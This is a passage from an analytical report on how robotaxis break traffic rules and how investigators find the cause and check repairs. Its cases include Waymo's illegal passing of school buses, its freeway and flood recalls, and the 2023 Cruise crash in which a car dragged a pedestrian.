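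Insurance data support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. Waymo's cars very probably crashed less than human drivers overall in the places studied, although the exact percentage is uncertain. This evidence doesn't cover other companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files federal crash reports, but it uses no mileage data, so it compares only the mix of crash types and cannot show whether any company's cars crash less.

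### Violations that cause no crash

A low crash rate is weak evidence that a fleet follows any particular rule. Suppose one in 10,000 illegal passes of a school bus injures a child. A fleet that passed 24 buses illegally would have a 99.8 per cent chance of injuring no children, so its crash record would almost certainly match that of a fleet that always waited. Even an injury would barely change the overall rate. Waymo's table above includes roughly 183 injury crashes, and one more would raise the rate from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles.

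Violations can reveal such a danger earlier because they are more common than injuries. In November 2026, California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The ban followed incidents in which robotaxis drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). Waymo's low published crash rates don't address the department's concern because they cover only surface streets.

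Only some violations are useful warnings. An auditor can probably learn little about the risk of injury from San Francisco's thousands of parking tickets. An auditor should give more weight to a violation if a small change in the circumstances, such as a worker standing in the closed lane, would have made it dangerous. In one of the Austin cases, a Waymo car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

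### The written rule or human practice

Human drivers often pass school buses illegally. Austin's cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before the present system, a district official told School Transportation News (*Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*). Officials say the vast majority involve human drivers. In the January 2026 case in which a remote assistant gave the wrong answer, the Waymo car was one of six vehicles to pass the bus, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). It had stopped at first, and other vehicles then went past.

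Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, while the school district holds them to Texas law. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident that its performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers" (Education Week, 2026). Waymo had already declined to suspend its service in Austin during school pick-up and drop-off times, saying that a software update had made its cars better than people in these situations (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). In its letter, the district counted 19 illegal passes, five of them after Waymo had assured it that software updates were in place. The count later reached 24.

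Waymo's claim might be true, but the public figures can't confirm it. Suppose Waymo's cars committed 24 of 7,000 violations, or 0.34 per cent. They would have done better than other drivers only if they made up more than 0.34 per cent of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and nobody has published that share.

The best argument for the human standard is that a robotaxi replaces a human driver. If it passes stopped school buses half as often as human drivers do, keeping it off the road until it never passes one could leave children in more danger. No amount of testing could establish a rate of exactly zero, since even a long record with no violations gives only the 3/n bound. Some written rules are also impossible to keep, such as a minimum speed in a traffic jam.

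But the district doesn't accept typical human driving as the standard even for humans, since it fines the drivers its cameras catch. California requires companies to certify that their cars can obey all the rules of the road before the cars carry paying passengers. A human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and it would become more lenient if people drove worse. School Transportation News puts the repeat rate among Austin's human drivers at 1 per cent. Comparing a whole fleet with one driver is unfair because the fleet meets far more buses, but its cars share a program, so a company that learns of one violation can correct every car.

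It therefore makes sense to define violations by the written rule, and to use the rate at which people break it to help decide how urgently to act. A fleet that breaks the school bus law less often than people do still has a fault to fix, but its lower rate may be a reason to let it keep driving in the meantime.

A car could obey a written rule, such as a speed limit, and still drive without enough caution. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), investigators plan to examine whether the car kept to the speed limit and whether it used "appropriate caution" with children nearby.

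## Finding the cause of a violation and checking the repair

A company that knows how often its cars pass stopped school buses still has to find out why. The fault might be in one line of the specification, a retrained network or the training of remote staff. Repairing the wrong part leaves the violation in place and may introduce another.

### The steps of an investigation

1. Establish what happened, using records that don't depend on the car's own perception, such as the bus's video.
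2. Replay the event with the software that was in the car, and confirm that the violation happens again.
3. Change one factor at a time, replaying the event after each change.
4. Place the fault in the policy, the specification, perception, prediction, planning or the work of a remote assistant.
5. Repair the fault, then test the repair on the original event, on variations of it, and on situations in which the old behaviour was correct.
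6. Release the repair and measure the violation rate in operation.

Changing one factor at a time separates causes from harmless errors in the log. Suppose a car passed a school bus and had also misjudged the speed of a cyclist. If investigators correct the cyclist's speed and the replayed car still passes the bus, the misjudged speed probably had nothing to do with the violation. Other corrections help to locate the fault:

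| Correction made in the replay | Where the fault probably lies if the car now waits |
|---|---|
| Enter "school bus, signals on" in the list of objects | Perception |
| Replace the forecasts with what other road users actually did | Prediction |
| Rank the duty to wait above the goal that overrode it | Planning |
| Change the remote assistant's answer | Remote assistance |

If the car still passes the bus after every correction, investigators should compare its behaviour with its specification. If the car did exactly what the specification required, that suggests a mistake in the specification, such as writing "arm" instead of "visual signal". If the specification also agrees with the statute, the fault is in the policy.

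A car's replays vary, so investigators need many for each correction. If the car passes the bus in 40 of 100 replays before a correction and in 2 of 100 afterwards, the corrected factor matters a great deal, but something else must explain the remaining two passes.

When a violation first appears after a software release, engineers can also search the release for the change that caused it. They build a version with half of the changes, replay the event, and keep halving whichever group produces the violation. For a release with 64 changes, this takes six rounds. The search works only if the changes can run separately and one of them is enough to produce the violation. A retrained network counts as a single change, so the search can identify the network as the cause but not what went wrong inside it.

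### How Waymo's cars began to drive past school buses

Waymo's school bus violations are among the best-documented public examples, although most of the information about their cause comes from Waymo. According to the recall report it filed with NHTSA, its cars have features to keep them from impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that was yielding to a school bus as impeding that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the bus's lamps were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

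| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | The release reaches the fleet widely |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the bus has retracted its arm |
| 25 September to 14 November | Waymo's cars receive 12 citations that it links to this behaviour |
| October | Engineers looking into a rise in such events identify the behaviour |
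| 30 October | A safety committee decides to send out a correction ahead of the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

The recall did not change any cars because Waymo, which owns the whole fleet, had finished updating them more than three weeks earlier. On 24 November, Tanya Topka (2025), director of NHTSA's defects office, had asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had a fix and whether it planned to file a recall for it.

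Waymo found the first event, which led to no citation, through its own monitoring. But eight weeks passed between that event and the end of the update, and the cars stayed in service throughout.

The violation needed both the old features and the new prediction method:

| | With the priority-vehicle features | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Old prediction method | Waits | Waits |
| New prediction method | Sometimes drives on | Waits |

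The column for cars with the features follows Waymo's account. The other column is inferred from the assumption that a car without such features would have no reason to clear the way. Engineers could have tested the features thoroughly before August and found nothing wrong. They could also have approved the new method after testing how accurately it forecast other vehicles' movements.

Waymo fixed the order of priorities so that keeping out of the way no longer outranks staying still for a school bus. The company listed "other enhancements" around school buses without describing them, and did not say whether it had corrected the predictions. If it had not, a car might still wrongly predict that it is blocking a vehicle in another situation where it should stay still.

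A Waymo case in Atlanta shows why investigators need outside records. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how, on 22 September, the car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then steered round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report of the case.

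The two accounts might describe the same car, but the car in Waymo's account slowed to 5 mph, while the one in Atlanta stopped. Waymo also credited its discovery to monitoring rather than to the media. The time and place in the car's log would show whether it was the same one.

### The wrong answer of 12 January 2026

The next well-documented violation happened differently. At about 7:55 on a clear morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The road had two lanes in each direction and a left-turn lane, with no divider, so Texas law required traffic on both sides to stop. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

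Three cars then overtook the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent the remote assistant, in Novi, Michigan, its question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth car passed the bus while the Waymo car waited. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, followed by the car behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed. Two days later, another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on a special-needs route.

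The November repair was unlikely to prevent the violation of 12 January. It changed which of two goals took priority, but this car waited until a person told it, in effect, that it didn't have to wait. The case therefore isn't evidence that the repair failed to do what it was designed to do. The distinction makes no difference to children at the bus stop, though, so a measure of whether Waymo's cars obey the school bus law should count both kinds of violation.

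The assistant's answer was wrong, but the design also let a single answer release the car. Replacing or retraining the assistant would not change that design. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause as of the preliminary account, published in March 2026.

### Whether the repair worked

Waymo said when it announced the recall in December 2025 that it believed the updates completed by 17 November had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, counted two failed fixes by the time the NTSB began investigating (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). He asked how anyone could be confident the next time a company announced that a problem was fixed.

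On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will assess whether the earlier recall's remedy was adequate and look for the causes of the later incidents. NHTSA found that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that NHTSA withheld the total as confidential. Austin had already counted 19 of its 24 violations by 24 November 2025, and Atlanta's schools recorded six. The public cases alone therefore probably don't make up that majority, and many of the later incidents presumably come from Waymo's confidential reports.

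The query could lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the repair failed. The later incidents show that the update did not end the violations. Most of the incidents came after the update, but this does not show that the violation rate rose or even stayed the same. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the update was complete, and almost a year has passed since. More people were also looking for violations in the later period.

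Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". If that is correct, luck is very unlikely to be the explanation. In the autumn of 2025 the cars received 12 citations in about seven weeks. At that rate, they would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November 2026.

The claim has limits. The first known event in Waymo's recall report did not lead to a citation, so a count of citations can miss violations, especially where school buses lack cameras like Austin's. Waymo might also have routed its cars away from school buses, which would protect children without making the cars better at following the rule. The wording also suggests that citations continued until about March, some four months after the update, so whatever stopped them probably came later.

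NHTSA had not announced a result by 23 November, when Reuters wrote in *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) that the update's effect was still an open question.

A company can make such disputes easier to settle by deciding, before it releases a repair, what to count, where the counts will come from and how long to watch. The Austin school district had put Waymo's violations at 1.5 a week. At that rate, two weeks would have passed without a violation only about 5 per cent of the time (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05), so two clean weeks would have suggested some improvement. To show that the rate had fallen by at least 90 per cent, the district would have needed about 20 clean weeks, which is more than half a school year. Both figures assume the same number of Waymo cars meeting the same number of buses.

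A staged release allows a better comparison. Waymo took twelve days to update its fleet, so during that time some cars had the old software and others had the new. If a company chooses at random which cars to update first, the two groups encounter similar buses in the same week, and any difference between their violation rates comes from the software or from chance. The comparison is short because a company shouldn't leave a known fault in half the fleet to improve the statistics. Investigators also need to know which software version the car was running at each violation during those days, since it might not yet have received the repair.

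Each violation after the repair needs its own investigation, which might show that the repair did not work in some situation, that it created a new fault, or that the cars already had a separate fault. In the first two cases, the repair needs to be changed. A separate fault, like the reliance on one remote answer, needs its own repair.

### Floods, closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo's other recalls of 2026 differ in how clearly the company could locate the fault. The simplest followed a single event on 20 April, when an empty car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, but it slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Perception had worked, so the fault was in the planner or its specification.

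The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if fast roads were likely to flood. It filed a recall of 3,791 vehicles in May while still developing a permanent remedy. A restriction like this reduces how often the cars encounter floods, so a lack of further incidents would not show that they now respond correctly to flooding.

The cause was harder to identify on freeways. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo said that the cars had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway dangers "and/or" had not recognised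 the construction zone.

The "and/or" leaves open whether the main fault was in planning or perception. Waymo's remedy addressed both. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Making the changes together was sensible because workers were at risk. But the road data can't show which change stopped the violations, or which fell short if they continue. Engineers can find out by replaying the April and May events with each change switched on by itself.

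The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo then recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car briefly used the hard shoulder to try to overtake police who were running what Californians call a traffic break. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic so that crews can work on the road ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, points out that a driver who has never seen one would probably still stay behind the police.

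After California's ban, Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, though it had no software fix ready. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. It is not yet clear whether the autumn events had the same cause as the spring ones.

Waymo filed a second recall at the same time, concerning police officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then blocked its view of the officer. According to Rivers, the problem was that the cars did not stay stopped. The rule here resembles the "until" in formula (2) for the school bus, because a driver whom an officer has stopped must wait until the officer signals again, even if a lorry passes in front of the officer. If a car checks only what it can see at each moment, nothing keeps it waiting once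 the officer disappears from view. This explanation is an inference, since Waymo's public statement did not describe the software fault. Waymo had completed the update for this recall by 6 November.

### The Cruise crash

The most serious case involved Cruise, a robotaxi company that belonged to General Motors. On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

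In its recall report that November, Cruise said the car had misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which the software was designed to move the car out of traffic. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that a side camera had shown the woman's legs throughout, but the car had not kept track of her. Perception had therefore failed on both the type of collision and the woman's position, and the planning software had correctly applied its rule to the wrong information.

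The rule is reasonable, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. It was dangerous here because a mistaken classification was enough to set the car moving. Waymo's cars did something similar at school buses when they left a safe, stationary position to clear the way for others. In both cases it would have been safer to require much stronger evidence before moving than before staying still.

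The Cruise case also shows why an investigation has to start with independent records. The company's first public accounts left out the dragging. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash. An investigator who relied on the company's accounts would have looked for the cause of the first impact but not for the reason the car moved again.

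### Checks that might have caught these failures

| Failure | Where the fault probably lay | A check that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo at school buses, autumn 2025 | Priorities in planning, exposed by a change in prediction | Replay recorded school bus encounters with every new release |
| Waymo in Austin, 12 January 2026 | A remote assistant, and a design that relied on one answer | Send assistants clips for which the right answer is known |
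| Waymo on a flooded road | Planning or the specification | Simulate deep water on roads with different speed limits |
| Waymo in closed freeway lanes | Perception, planning or both | Compare planned routes with published closures, and test gaps between cones on a track |
| Waymo and police hand signals | Possibly no memory of the officer's last signal | Hide the officer behind a passing lorry in a track test |
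| Cruise | Perception of the collision, and the rule to pull over | Simulate crashes that leave a person under the car |

The checks in the last column are inferences, and the companies may have run some of them and still missed the fault. For the school bus release, the replay would have needed to continue in a simulator after the car decided to move, and to include buses that stood still for a minute or more. A monitor for formula (2) could then have flagged every early start. Engineers could also have compared how often the new and old releases judged a car to be in the way of a stopped school bus. A sudden rise would have been a warning even if no simulated car had driven on.

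The company can easily test the remote assistants and use their error rate in its design. Suppose they wrongly answer "No" to 1 in 200 questions about active school buses. If the car needs the same answer from two people before it passes, and their errors are independent, the rate falls to 1 in 40,000. Their errors won't be fully independent if both see the same blurred picture, so the car should also stay where it is whenever its own cameras detect flashing lamps.

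None of these checks would find a danger that nobody thought to include. For example, an engineer who had never driven in California might not know about traffic breaks. The main protection against such gaps is monitoring the fleet in operation, which reveals a gap only after the first violation.

### When a single cause can be named

Investigators can reasonably call one factor the cause if changing it alone stops the violation and changing any other factor does not. The misplaced bracket in the invented rule for entering an intersection would qualify, because correcting it keeps the car out of an occupied intersection without any other change to the program.

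Waymo's school bus case does not qualify, because either restoring the old prediction method or reordering the priorities would have stopped that behaviour. The priority-vehicle features could already override the duty to wait before the August release, so another software change might have triggered the same behaviour later, even though the cars had behaved differently until then. The new prediction method is the more useful cause to examine when reviewing how Waymo tests its releases, while the order of priorities is more useful when repairing the car.

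Koopman asked at the time whether the violations were an old problem or a new one. By Waymo's account, the behaviour was new, although a contributing factor was old. This supports his warning that a long safety record may be weak evidence about the next version's safety, because different software drove the earlier miles.

Sometimes the one-factor test finds no cause. Suppose a car's perception misses the bus's lamps, and its planner would have driven on anyway to make room for an ambulance. Correcting only perception or only the planner doesn't stop the violation, because either fault alone is enough to cause it. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a formal definition of causation that addresses this problem. Roughly, a factor can count as a cause if the outcome depends on it once certain other factors are held at suitable values. Investigators can apply the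 idea by correcting the planner first, then testing whether correcting perception stops the violation. The work grows quickly, since ten suspected factors make 45 pairs to test.

Faults in learned components are harder to explain. Investigators may establish that a network mistook a front impact for a side impact without knowing why. To test whether a lack of similar crashes in the training data caused the mistake, they would have to add some and retrain the network, which would also change its other behaviour. A report might therefore name the network as the faulty component but describe the missing data only as a probable contributor.

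The two federal agencies ask different questions about the same events. NHTSA can seek a recall, so it needs to identify a defect and a remedy. In a December 2025 letter, it asked Waymo for the "causal and contributing factors" in each incident, wording that allows for several factors. It also asked for the failure mechanism, meaning how the fault produced the behaviour. NHTSA's standard recall form has a box for describing the cause, but Waymo left it empty in its reports on school buses, floods and construction zones, and gave what explanation it had elsewhere on the form.

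The NTSB cannot order a recall. It usually identifies several contributing causes and addresses separate recommendations to the manufacturer, the operator and the regulator, none of whom has to follow them. In the January case, it could recommend that Waymo stop letting a car proceed on the basis of a single answer, and that regulators set standards for remote assistance. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.
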